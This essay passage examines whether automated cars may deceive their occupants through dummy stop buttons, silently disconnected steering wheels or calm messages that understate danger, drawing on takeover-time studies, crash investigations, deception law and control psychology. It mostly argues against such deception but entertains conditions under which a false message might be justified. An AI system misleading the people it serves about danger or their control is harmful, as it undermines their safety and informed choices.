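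The difficulty is that the system may wrongly judge a crash unavoidable, and the person then loses a real chance to steer away. Even when a collision is certain, braking can make it much less severe. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² for the last two seconds before impact slows from 100 km/h to about 42 km/h and hits with less than a fifth of the energy. People survive crashes like that, but someone struggling to steer may have their arms across the airbag when it inflates instead of sitting back against the headrest. A survivor may also believe for years that their steering caused a passenger's death.

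A false steering wheel can comfort someone in the last two seconds before a crash only if they have believed until then that it works, so the manufacturer has to mislead every owner on every trip. The first crash investigation would probably expose the deception.

These problems disappear if we assume that the system is never wrong, nobody survives and nobody finds out. Under those assumptions I would hesitate, and so would other readers, because the lie resembles the one the police tell the widow.

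 No manufacturer can build a car to those assumptions, however, because the car would need to know things that no sensor can tell it.

### A calm voice that understates danger

In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 near Java. The captain, Eric Moody, told the passengers, "We have a small problem. All four engines have stopped." The crew restarted the engines and landed safely in Jakarta. "Small" was an understatement, but the second sentence made the danger clear. A car can likewise tell passengers the truth in a calm voice.

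Whether understating a danger harms passengers depends on what they would do if they knew the full truth. If the car is already braking comfortably for the deer, they don't need to know that the system first estimated a 3 per cent chance of a collision. But if the battery is overheating, "we are making a short stop" could keep them in their seats when they should be getting out. "Stay belted until the car stops, then get out on the right and walk away from it" is just as calm and tells them how to get to safety.

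That leaves the passenger who would open the door if they knew about the faulty motor. A truthful instruction ("keep the doors closed, the car is stopping") may be enough. A lock that holds while the car is moving would protect passengers whatever they believed, but it would need an emergency release. A false message could be justified only if such measures failed and the company had evidence that the message prevents more injuries than it causes.

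### Agreeing to it before the trip

Consent makes the most difference to whether the calm voice is acceptable. A rider could choose in the app between a full commentary and hearing only what they need to do, much as some patients ask their doctor not to discuss a prognosis. For a rider who chose the second option, leaving out the danger respects that choice. The car should still give safety instructions, and one rider cannot consent for the others in the car.

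Agreeing to outright falsehoods does more harm. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied the external displays that automated cars use to signal to people outside. The researchers warned only one of two groups of participants that the display might deceive them. The warned group trusted the display less, whether or not it had deceived them. A passenger who has agreed that the car may falsely say "everything is fine" would likewise have reason to doubt that message even when it is true.

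An owner could agree that the steering wheel will disconnect when the system calculates that a crash is unavoidable. This would be closer to a conditional override than to a deception because the owner would know about the limit, although they might still be fooled about whether the wheel had disconnected at a given moment. The arrangement could be tolerable for an owner who understood and wanted it, but their agreement would not cover a friend who borrowed the car.

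Consent cannot justify a dummy stop button. A rider who knows that the button does not work is no longer deceived and gets no comfort from it, while one who has agreed only that "some controls may not work" cannot tell which control to use in an emergency. Nodder, in *How deceptive is your persuasive design*, would also accept implied consent, but that suits a magic show, where people have paid to be fooled, and not a taxi ride.

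### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not intend the harm. The preamble also makes an exception for lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, for example with the patient's explicit consent. This exception would probably protect the robot that under-reports a patient's force.

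A voice that persuades passengers to stay in a burning car could meet this test, while one that plays down a deer the car easily avoids could not. A disconnected button is not an AI system, so the ban would cover it only if a court treated it as part of one.

The EU AI Act treats AI that serves as a safety component of a car as high-risk, but Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, leaves most of the regulation of such systems to vehicle law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 5, which contains the ban on deception, is not among the few provisions that Article 2(2) keeps in force for these systems, so on a literal reading the ban does not cover them directly. A safety system that lies to passengers about an emergency might therefore escape the ban, although a court might not accept that reading. The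 ban would still apply to an entertainment assistant that is not a safety component. EU consumer law separately prohibits traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions about a product, whether or not AI is involved.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product. The Commission does not have to prove intent to deceive, and it presumes that safety claims are material.

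A dummy button marked STOP would very probably fail this test, because a reasonable rider would believe the label and might refuse to ride without a stop button. The inert wheel could be challenged on the same grounds if the company had led buyers to think that it always worked. A disclaimer in the terms of service would be unlikely to help, because the Commission judges the overall impression and does not accept that fine print corrects a misleading claim.

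## Whether human takeovers help in an emergency

How much an occupant loses by having a dummy control depends on what they could have done with a real one. A person may take over from an automated car because the car has signalled them to, or unprompted because it has missed a hazard. They may also interfere with a manoeuvre the car has already begun.

The same takeover can help in one of these situations and do harm in another. Suppose the person in the lorry example starts braking hard 2.25 seconds after the lorry comes into view, which is about average in experiments on urgent takeovers, and hits it at roughly 80 km/h. If the car had not detected the lorry, the braking removes more than a third of the energy of a 100 km/h crash. If the car was already stopping and handed over control at once, the same response causes the crash, as in the earlier braking example.

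### Answering the car's request

Most research is about takeovers that the car requests. Researchers measure the takeover time, from the request to the driver's first effective input, and compare it with the *time budget*, which runs from the request until the car reaches a situation it can't handle, such as a blocked lane.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) combined a review of earlier studies with a new experiment. According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the review covered 25 studies with time budgets averaging 6.4 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.96 seconds.

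Most of those studies put drivers under pressure. Eriksson and Stanton measured how long people take without it. They had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The car prompted them to take over at random intervals, with no deadline. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those reading were slower, and their times varied more.

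Someone who takes 25 seconds to take over when nothing is urgent might take five in an emergency, so the longest times don't show how fast those drivers could have been. But they are evidence that a time budget taken from emergency experiments may be too short for everyday handovers. Eriksson warned that a seven-second budget, for example, could rush drivers into swerving or braking harshly when they are only leaving the motorway.

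Zhang and colleagues pooled far more evidence, from 129 studies and 4,556 people. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Some of the differences between conditions were large:

- Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.
- People were a second faster the second time they took over.
- A sound or vibration produced responses 1.41 seconds faster than a purely visual request, though few studies tested this.
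- People took longer when they had longer. A large time budget added 1.35 seconds compared with a small one.

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first input, so it doesn't show whether that input was the right one. Several of the studies found that when time was short, drivers swerved and braked quickly but dangerously. Drivers with time to spare often check the mirrors or adjust their posture before taking over, so a slow takeover can be a careful one.

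The pooled average takeover times may also be too low, because drivers who never reacted had no takeover time to include. But only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond more slowly than they would on a road because they know a crash can't hurt them.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

If a designer sets the time budget at the average takeover time, a large share of drivers will not have enough time to take over. Adding a few seconds helps, but the number needed depends on how much takeover times vary. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that takeover times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow responses.

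| Evidence | Time budget | Mean takeover time | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 studies reviewed by Eriksson and Stanton | 0 to 30 s | 2.96 s | Standard deviation 1.96 s, between reported times |
| All conditions in Zhang and colleagues | Varied | 2.72 s | Standard deviation 1.45 s, between condition averages |
| Urgent conditions in Zhang and colleagues | 8 s or less, or told to react at once | 2.25 s | Standard deviation 0.81 s, between condition averages |
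| Young drivers in heavy traffic, from an experiment in Liang and colleagues | 7 s | 3.52 s | Standard deviation 1.17 s, between drivers |

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean. In the last row it describes differences between individuals, but in the first three it describes differences between groups or experiments, so those three standard deviations can't be used to estimate how many individual drivers would miss a deadline.

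An invented example shows how much the spread in takeover times matters. Suppose drivers of two car models both take 3 seconds on average to take over, and their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape. In the first model the standard deviation is 1 second, and about 28 drivers in 10,000 take longer than 7 seconds. In the second it is 1.5 seconds, and about 210 do. For only 28 drivers in 10,000 to exceed the time budget in the second model, the designer would have to extend it from 7 seconds to almost 10.

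Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from drivers beyond the 99.999th percentile of takeover time, such as someone asleep at the wheel, and that their data cannot establish a safe time budget. Such extreme cases may not fit any distribution of takeover times. A few more seconds won't help a driver who does not wake up, so the car has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without the driver, which makes the takeover time less important.

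Liang and colleagues favour a time budget that adapts to the driver. The car would predict how long that driver will need, then add a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. In the experiments they compared, researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds and had about 6 seconds left, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver's first input.

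This seems better than one time budget for everyone, but it depends on the car detecting slow drivers before it issues any request. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The lorry case allows less than three seconds, which is too short for a time budget of this length.

### Requests in real traffic

Takeovers on real roads can be much faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four manufacturers with an overall average of 1.14 seconds, and company averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers were probably trained staff whose job was to watch the road, which may explain the difference as much as being on a real road does.

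Ordinary drivers took over faster as they gained experience in *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, a study of twenty people in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their car seemed to drive itself, but a hidden human was driving, a set-up known as a Wizard of Oz experiment. These were routine handovers in congestion, however, and owners of a reliable car may get little practice at urgent ones.

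In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues used a similar set-up in Dutch traffic jams in November 2024. Their eight participants, all professionals who assess other people's driving, received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over. They also took over 43 times without a request, sometimes because the car had left a large gap to the vehicle in front. They kept watching the traffic even though level 3 automation would have allowed them not to.

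Those 43 takeovers show that experts anticipated trouble, but not that they prevented any crashes, because the participants sat in the back seat with a steering wheel that did not steer while a professional in the front did all the driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers can need at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they look at the road as much as in normal driving. A driver who brakes after two seconds may therefore still know little about what is in the next lane.

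### Seeing the obstacle and hitting it

People can also take over when the car has not asked them to, which is the case that matters most to supporters of an unconditional override. It seems reasonable to expect a driver who is looking straight at an obstacle to avoid it.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested emergency takeovers with 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Participants supervised a car that drove very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then changed lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the participants' car did not respond. In two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object.

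In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the recordings of those 76 drivers. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead vehicle, and reappeared when the test car was about 60 metres away, or roughly three seconds at 70 km/h. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

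None of the 21 drivers who crashed used the brakes. About a third never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer. Almost all said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had warned them that it might not react to objects in the lane. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how soon they steered or how many crashed.

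Trust did seem to matter. All 21 crashes were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. The other 26 reported low trust, and they typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for those with high trust. However, the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings can't show that trust caused the crashes. Someone who had just hit a stationary car may have reported high trust to explain why they had not steered.

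The track also differed from a road because it had no other traffic, the "stationary car" was a balloon, and an experimenter sat in the back. A driver on a motorway might be more afraid of a real lorry and react sooner, or might have nowhere to steer because the next lane is full of traffic.

The result is evidence against relying on supervision. It is also evidence against removing the controls from supervised cars, because the drivers avoided 55 crashes that the car would have had without them. Their rescue rate, *r* in the earlier comparison of crashes prevented and caused, was therefore 72 per cent, but they had been instructed and reminded to watch the road. The rate would presumably be much lower for a robotaxi passenger reading a book.

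### Cars that make drivers watch more closely

If drivers stop acting because a car almost always works, a car that fails more often might keep them ready. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested a version of this idea with 48 people in a simulated suburb. Some drove with automatic braking that missed hazards, some with braking that worked perfectly, and some with braking that gave false alarms. Drivers were more vigilant when the braking was less sensitive, and they did better when the system finally failed in a potentially fatal situation. Drivers also performed worse with more automation, whether the braking tended to miss hazards or give false alarms.

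The cars in the experiment were described as level 3, but drivers had to monitor the system, which is a level 2 task under SAE International's definitions. The results therefore apply best to driver assistance.

They don't show that missing more hazards makes a car safer overall. In a hypothetical example, a car misses one dangerous hazard over some distance, and its relaxed driver catches such hazards 60 per cent of the time, so there are 0.4 crashes on average. A less sensitive car misses five over the same distance, so its driver needs to be more watchful. Even if that driver catches 85 per cent of them, there are 0.75 crashes on average.

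A manufacturer could try to keep drivers vigilant without the misses by giving them regular harmless tasks, such as driving for a few minutes of each trip. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators sometimes run the plant by hand. It is unclear whether this would have helped the 21 drivers, because they were already looking at the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act.

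### Pulling against a swerve

A person can also interfere when the car is already avoiding the hazard. Interference may be quite rare when the manoeuvre is gentle. In *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023), a car travelling at 45 mph on a test track braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. The people in the driver's seat had spent about two hours with the car and believed it was driving itself. Of the 34 with usable video, two intervened, both by braking safely. About a third reached for the steering wheel.

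Those manoeuvres were mild, at about 0.3 g, or 3 m/s². A car braking as hard as it can for a lorry would decelerate more than twice as quickly. Under Regulation 157, the situation would not have counted as an imminent risk of collision, so the car would have had no emergency grounds for delaying an override. The participants also knew that an experimenter in the back had a second set of controls and could take over for safety, which may have made some of them less likely to intervene.

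Simulator studies that Britten and colleagues summarise found more interference. In one, 16 to 26 per cent of drivers intervened while the car was braking hard for a vehicle that had cut in, and some of those interventions led to collisions. In another, more than half intervened during a minimal risk manoeuvre by the car. Other experimenters told drivers to take over during a critical lane change, and the drivers tended to leave the lane or hit the obstacle. Because these drivers were told to intervene, that result doesn't show how often people would choose to.

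An automatic swerve is harder to protect from interference than automatic braking, because the driver may be holding the steering wheel when it starts to turn. Steer-by-wire lets the car briefly disconnect the steering wheel so the driver's arms cannot resist the swerve.

Researchers compared connected and disconnected steering with 45 people on a test track, using a real obstacle in one scenario and a false alarm in the other. With the wheel temporarily disconnected, the car avoided the obstacle better, but drivers were less able to correct the unnecessary swerve in the false alarm. They could still regain control by steering hard enough the other way, but they had only a second or two to realise the swerve was wrong and do this.

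A simulator experiment with 48 people compared a disconnected steering wheel with two connected ones, which held the car's chosen course either firmly or loosely. The firm setting led to significantly fewer collisions than the loose one when the car was right to swerve, but significantly more when the automation was faulty. Disconnecting the wheel did not seem to have much effect on how long it took to hand control back. Drivers with a connected wheel could make up for some but not all of the faults.

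Whether the car should disconnect the steering wheel during an automatic swerve depends on how often it swerves for no reason. As a made-up example, suppose disconnecting the wheel prevents 10 crashes in every 100 justified swerves and causes 40 in every 100 false ones. Disconnecting it is then worthwhile only if justified swerves outnumber false ones by more than four to one. The ratio would have to be higher if false swerves led to worse crashes, for example if they sent the car into oncoming traffic, while failing to make a justified swerve meant hitting a stationary car.

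The University of the Bundeswehr Munich describes a further difficulty at the end of the manoeuvre. If the driver has turned the steering wheel while it was disconnected, its position no longer matches that of the tyres. Reconnecting them suddenly could make the car lurch, so the car has to realign them first or hand over gradually.

If a driver turns a disconnected wheel to the left just as the car swerves left by itself, it will seem to the driver that their steering worked. They may think they saved the car, and rely on their reflexes more next time. A driver who turned right while the car went left would be more likely to notice the mismatch, but might conclude that the steering had failed. Steering angles and collision counts don't measure these beliefs, but researchers could easily add a question to these experiments, straight after the swerve, about who had been steering. The answers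 would matter to anyone who plans to disconnect a wheel without telling the driver.

### Correcting a car that brakes for nothing

A person is sometimes right to intervene, for example when a car brakes for a shadow on the motorway. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* questions whether drivers can take control immediately whenever a partly automated system malfunctions.

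A simulator experiment with 32 people gives some reason to doubt that human takeovers help in an emergency. When a car with driver assistance braked for no reason, 25 participants failed to override it with the accelerator. Half of the 32 had received information about the system like that in a real car's manual. In another scenario, the system reached its limits, and none of the participants controlled the situation safely. Their steering reactions were slower because they had to move their hands back to the wheel.

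When a car brakes hard, a driver may reasonably wait before pressing the accelerator, assuming that the car has detected something they missed. By the time they are confident that the road is empty, the car may have lost most of its speed. This makes an override less useful in practice against phantom braking, at least for drivers who have never experienced such braking. It doesn't justify blocking the accelerator, because that would have prevented the seven people who did press it from correcting the car.

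### What Tesla's crashes show

Experiments cannot put people in real danger, so it is important to check their results against crash records. The largest official US investigation of driver assistance was NHTSA's EA22-002, on Tesla's Autopilot.

The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022, after looking at 16 crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars had registered hands on the wheel.

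Autopilot withdrew less than a second before impact, which left drivers no useful time to act. They could have overridden it by steering or braking at any point in those eight seconds, but an override only helps a driver who knows they need it. The Volvo drivers behaved in much the same way, which suggests that their inaction was not just a product of the test track.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had examined 956 reported crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. It set aside about half for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

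| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or respond to | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road where grip was poor, for instance on a wet surface | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot | 111 |

Among the crashes into obstacles, the agency identified 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In most of the crashes it analysed, the driver either did nothing to avoid the hazard or acted late. The 211 crashes killed 14 people.

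The 111 crashes after an accidental switch-off are the best evidence from the road that an immediate override can itself cause crashes. In these cases the car responded at once to a human input, but the human had not meant to take over and may have thought the car was still steering. A clearer mode indicator or a deliberate two-step switch, of the kind that Regulation 157 requires, might have prevented some of these crashes.

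We can't tell from any of these figures how often drivers prevent a crash by taking over. If a driver sees the fire engine and steers round it, there is no crash and usually no report. The Engadget reviewer who grabbed the wheel of the Mercedes would not appear in crash records. Autopilot drivers may have avoided thousands of obstacles for each one they hit, or only a few.

The files also underrepresent minor crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learned of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and that only about 18 per cent of police-reported crashes set off an airbag. The investigation therefore can't give a reliable crash rate for Autopilot or a comparison with other manufacturers.

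### Counting what test drivers prevent

Companies that test automated cars have better records of successful takeovers. California has required companies with a testing permit to report each year how often their test drivers had to disengage the system. A disengagement counts if the technology failed or if safe driving required the driver to take over immediately.

In 2020, Waymo reported 21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles in California, or about one every 30,000 miles. Such figures are a poor basis for ranking companies, though journalists often used them that way. Each company decided for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety, and it could improve its figure by testing on easier streets or telling its drivers to wait longer. The figure also doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

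In a paper published in October 2020, Waymo tried to work out whether human takeovers helped. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because the software has changed so much. It covered 6.1 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area, nearly all of it with a trained person behind the wheel. Whenever that person had taken over, engineers simulated what the car would have done next and how other road users would probably have reacted.

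The simulations produced 29 collisions or minor contacts that the test drivers had presumably prevented, and another 18 actually happened. Most of the 47 were minor, and nearly all involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. Test drivers seem to have prevented about one contact per 210,000 miles, compared with one disengagement per 30,000 miles. This suggests that most disengagements would not have ended in a collision, although the two figures come from different cities and partly different years.

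This is some of the most direct evidence that human takeovers help, because it compares each takeover with an estimate of what would have happened without it. But the estimate relies on Waymo's own models of how its car and other people would have behaved. If the simulated motorist behind the car brakes sooner than a real one would, the simulation misses a crash that the test driver prevented. Test drivers are also trained, sober and paid to stay alert, though the one in the fatal Tempe crash of 2018 still did not stop the car in time.

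In 2022, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the driver who had to respond to another road user's mistake. A model of an unimpaired human who never looks away from the danger avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes, while Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent.

The human model is better than most real drivers, so this is a demanding comparison for the software. But the model and the software each drove alone, so their overall percentages don't show how well a car that combined them would do. It could do better than 75 per cent if the human avoided some of the crashes that the software did not, or worse if the human's steering disrupted some of the software's successful manoeuvres. Finding out would require simulating the two sharing the controls.

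Waymo's later safety figures, such as those for the 56.7 million miles discussed earlier, come from cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so there are no test drivers' takeovers to simulate. Robotaxi companies could apply the same method to passengers' stop requests. For each request made at speed, engineers could simulate the next 30 seconds with the car ignoring the request, pulling over when it can, or braking at once. They could then estimate how often passengers notice a danger that the software has missed, and how often an immediate stop would have endangered the passengers.

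## Whether felt control calms people, and whether it must be real

A stop button that passengers hardly ever press may still be worth having if it makes the ride less frightening. Psychologists have studied the calming effect of control since about 1970, mostly with electric shocks, noise and bad air. In several of their experiments, people given a control that did nothing were calmer than people given no control. These results are the best available evidence for dummy controls, but nobody in those experiments was in real danger, and most of the experiments ended before anyone had much reason to doubt the control.

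### Shocks, noise and carbon dioxide

In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel gave 40 people six-second electric shocks, and they had to react as fast as they could when each one began. After ten trials, the researchers told half of them that faster reactions would now shorten the shocks, and told the other half only that the shocks would be shorter. Everyone then got three-second shocks, however fast they reacted. The people who believed they had control were less aroused, as measured by skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Their conductance rose less when a shock began and had fewer spontaneous jumps.

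The participants had good reason to believe in the fake control, because the shocks did get shorter, as the researchers had promised. A dummy stop button is harder to keep believing in, because anyone who presses it will see that the car doesn't stop.

At about the same time, David Glass and Jerome Singer played unpredictable bursts of loud noise to students while they worked. They gave some students a button that would supposedly stop the noise, but asked them not to press it unless they had to. Almost nobody did, according to a popular retelling, Squash Magazine's *Will's World Control* (2011). The main benefit appeared after the noise ended, when the students who had been given the button persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes. Because so few students pressed it, it hardly mattered whether the button worked. But the experiment was about the after-effects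 of an annoyance, so it doesn't show that a button reduces fear while something frightening is happening.

In 1989, William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air containing 5.5 per cent carbon dioxide for 15 minutes, which makes people breathless and often brings on a panic attack. The researchers told the patients that whenever a light came on, they could turn a dial to reduce the carbon dioxide. The light stayed on for ten patients and never came on for the other ten, but the dial had no effect for either group. Eight of the ten patients without the light had a panic attack, compared with two of the ten with it. Those who believed they had control also reported less anxiety, milder symptoms and fewer catastrophic thoughts.

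The fake control had a large effect, but a later experiment found nothing like it. *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation*, published in 1999, tested 37 patients with panic disorder and 16 people without it. Some watched a video explaining how to use a working dial to reduce the carbon dioxide. Others watched a video that repeatedly assured them they were safe, or one that gave only basic information. The three groups of patients panicked at similar rates. The reassured patients felt less breathless than those given basic information when the air contained 5 per cent carbon dioxide, but not at 7 per cent.

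The 1999 experiment was better controlled, because the people who judged whether a patient had panicked did not know which video the patient had seen. But it had only about a dozen patients in each group, and the researchers estimated that it had little better than an even chance of detecting the effect they expected. The two experiments therefore leave it unclear whether control prevents panic attacks. Neither gives any reason to think that a fake dial would calm people better than a real one.

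### Who is calmed, and why

Felt control may help mainly people who frighten easily. Telch, Silverman and Schmidt (1996), in *Effects of Anxiety Sensitivity and Perceived Control on Emotional Responding*, studied 72 students with no history of panic disorder who were either unusually afraid of sensations such as a racing heart or unusually untroubled by them. Every student drank about as much caffeine as four cups of coffee contain. The researchers put a supposed antidote on the table for half of them and asked them to try their hardest not to take it. They told the rest that the effects would probably last several hours whatever the students did.

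Nobody took the antidote. Among the fearful students, the average score for panic symptoms 75 minutes later was 3.6 with the antidote on the table and 9.1 without it. Among the untroubled students, it was 1.6 and 1.7. This fits the idea that control calms only people who are fearful to begin with, although the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

The comparison may also overstate the antidote's effect, since hearing that an unpleasant feeling will last for hours could itself be frightening. The antidote did not reliably prevent panic. Only three students had a panic attack, and two of them had the antidote beside them.

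A control that people have to use can make them less calm. Weinstein, Quigley and Mordkoff (2002), in *Influence of control and physical effort on cardiovascular reactivity*, point out that in most earlier studies, heart rate and blood pressure reacted more strongly in people who had control over something unpleasant than in people who had none. In many of those studies, people had to work at a task to have control, whereas an antidote that stays on the table takes no effort. If the same is true in cars, a nervous person might be calmer as a robotaxi passenger with a stop button than as the driver of a level 2 car, who has far more control but has to keep using it.

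*Controllability and human stress* (1979) offers the Minimax hypothesis as an explanation of why control calms people. People who can end something unpleasant themselves believe there is a limit to how bad it can get, while people who cannot end it have no such guarantee, even if it turns out to be equally mild. A stop button would then calm a rider by setting a limit on the danger, even if the rider never pressed it.

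This explanation is plausible, and it bears on what designers should tell riders. Riders who think the button stops the car within seconds may be calmer than those who know the car may first spend half a minute looking for a lay-by, because they believe in a tighter limit on the danger. A company could therefore make riders calmer by not mentioning the delay, but it would be misleading them about how tightly the button limits the danger. The hypothesis might also explain why many people are relaxed in an airliner, where they have no controls. They may trust the pilots to limit the danger more dependably than they could themselves.

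### A little real influence

People often feel they have influence where they have none, even when no one has installed a fake control. Ellen Langer named this "the illusion of control" in a 1975 paper. In one experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When Langer later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although choosing a ticket did not improve its chances of winning.

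A rider who picks the seat, the route and the music may likewise feel more in charge of how the ride turns out. But the prices Langer's office workers asked for their lottery tickets are weak evidence of how calm people feel in a car that has just braked hard, since the workers had nothing to be afraid of. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore also found in 2011 that people with a lot of real control tended to underestimate it. Some passengers may therefore get less comfort than they should from a working stop button, because they doubt that it does much.

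Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) tested how much real influence people need before they will accept an algorithm. Their participants had to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and could use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. When they could not change the model's predictions, 32 per cent chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to ten points, 73 per cent did. In another experiment, a limit of two points worked almost as well as a limit of ten.

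The participants had very little control and knew exactly how little, yet most of them were satisfied with it, which suggests that passengers may not need a convincing fake. A car could offer something similar at low risk, for instance by letting riders ask for a longer gap to the vehicle in front or a speed 10 km/h below the limit. This may not reassure someone who is frightened, though, because the participants were choosing a forecasting method at a desk and risked nothing worse than a smaller bonus.

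### Felt control in cars

Carmakers have plenty of unease to reduce. A recent Pew survey found that 70 per cent of American adults were uncomfortable with driverless cars, according to Arab News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026). In early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA found that about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13 per cent would trust one.

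The percentage alone does not show that people are uneasy because they lack control, which is the explanation given in the Arab News headline. People may fear software errors, being stranded or other road users, and a stop button would help with some of these fears more than others. Most people who answer such surveys have never ridden in a driverless car, so the figures are better evidence of how many people hesitate to book a first ride than of how riders feel during one.

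Research on cars has mostly measured trust, which is related to calm but isn't the same thing. *EMMI* (Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a German project on trust in automated driving. It reports that people generally trust an automated system more if they can overrule it, even if they never do. For the latter point, it cites only a 2016 paper by Kristin Schaefer and Edward Straub on removing the steering wheel and pedals. *EMMI* sets out a research plan and contains no experiment of its own on the question.

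If the claim is right, an override could benefit people much more than one would expect from how often they use it. But Oetermann and colleagues also warn that people who have lost track of the traffic may endanger themselves when they take over. They therefore propose "indirect guidance", in which the occupants influence what the car does while the system still drives. That would give passengers the kind of small, real influence that satisfied most people in the forecasting experiments.

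A car can also give people a false sense of control just by talking to them. *Automation's Not Perfect But Neither Are We* (2023) draws on the research that Langer began and applies it to automated driving, with an online study of 99 people and a short experiment with 21. People felt more in control when the vehicle told them more about what it was doing, and when that information sounded more human. Knowing what a car is about to do doesn't give people any power to change it, so at least part of this feeling was an illusion.

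These small, preliminary studies suggest that a company could mislead passengers about their control without installing any dummy buttons, and probably without meaning to. A friendly voice that announces every lane change may lead passengers to think it can also respond to objections. If it can't, a sentence at the start of the trip ("I can't take driving instructions, but you can stop the car here") would correct the impression.

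A steering wheel can unsettle passengers instead of calming them. One passenger in a simulator study at Oxford reported being startled when the wheel moved abruptly by itself. A wheel that turns on its own may remind nervous passengers that they aren't steering.

None of these studies put passengers in a moving vehicle with an emergency control that secretly did nothing. In the Dutch traffic-jam study, participants had a steering wheel that did not steer, but the researchers used it to record when people would take over, not to test whether it calmed them. The case for a dummy stop button in a car therefore relies on extending results from studies of shocks, noise and caffeine.

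Researchers could test it directly with a hidden human driver, who would keep everyone safe even if the button did nothing. IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief* describes a Stanford study in which 35 people rode on real roads with a partition hiding the driver. The consent form stated clearly that a licensed driver would be operating the car. Eight of the 35 still believed the car was driving itself, and some of them had not read the form properly. A company that discloses its dummy controls in the terms of service should expect many riders to miss the disclosure.

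Such an experiment would need to continue after riders have pressed the button. Until then, they can't tell a dummy from a working button, so finding that the two are equally calming would prove very little. It would be more useful to compare riders who have pressed a working button with riders who have pressed a dummy, on that trip and the next one.

### Whether the truth makes people panic

The case for false reassurance assumes that people would panic if they knew the truth. Sociologists who study disasters have found that panic is much rarer than films suggest. Enrico Quarantelli argued from the 1950s onwards that most people in a disaster behave sensibly given what they know, and Lee Clarke came to a similar conclusion in a 2002 article, *Panic: Myth or Reality?* John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the July 2005 bombings on London's transport system, and found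 far more reports of people helping strangers than of people pushing past them.

Quarantelli thought people were likely to flee in panic when they believed they might soon be trapped, felt powerless, and felt alone. Most passengers in a bombed train had other people around them, but a robotaxi rider may be alone. If the car doesn't respond to the stop button while the cabin fills with smoke, that rider will also be trapped and powerless. The reassuring findings about crowds may therefore apply less well to a single passenger.

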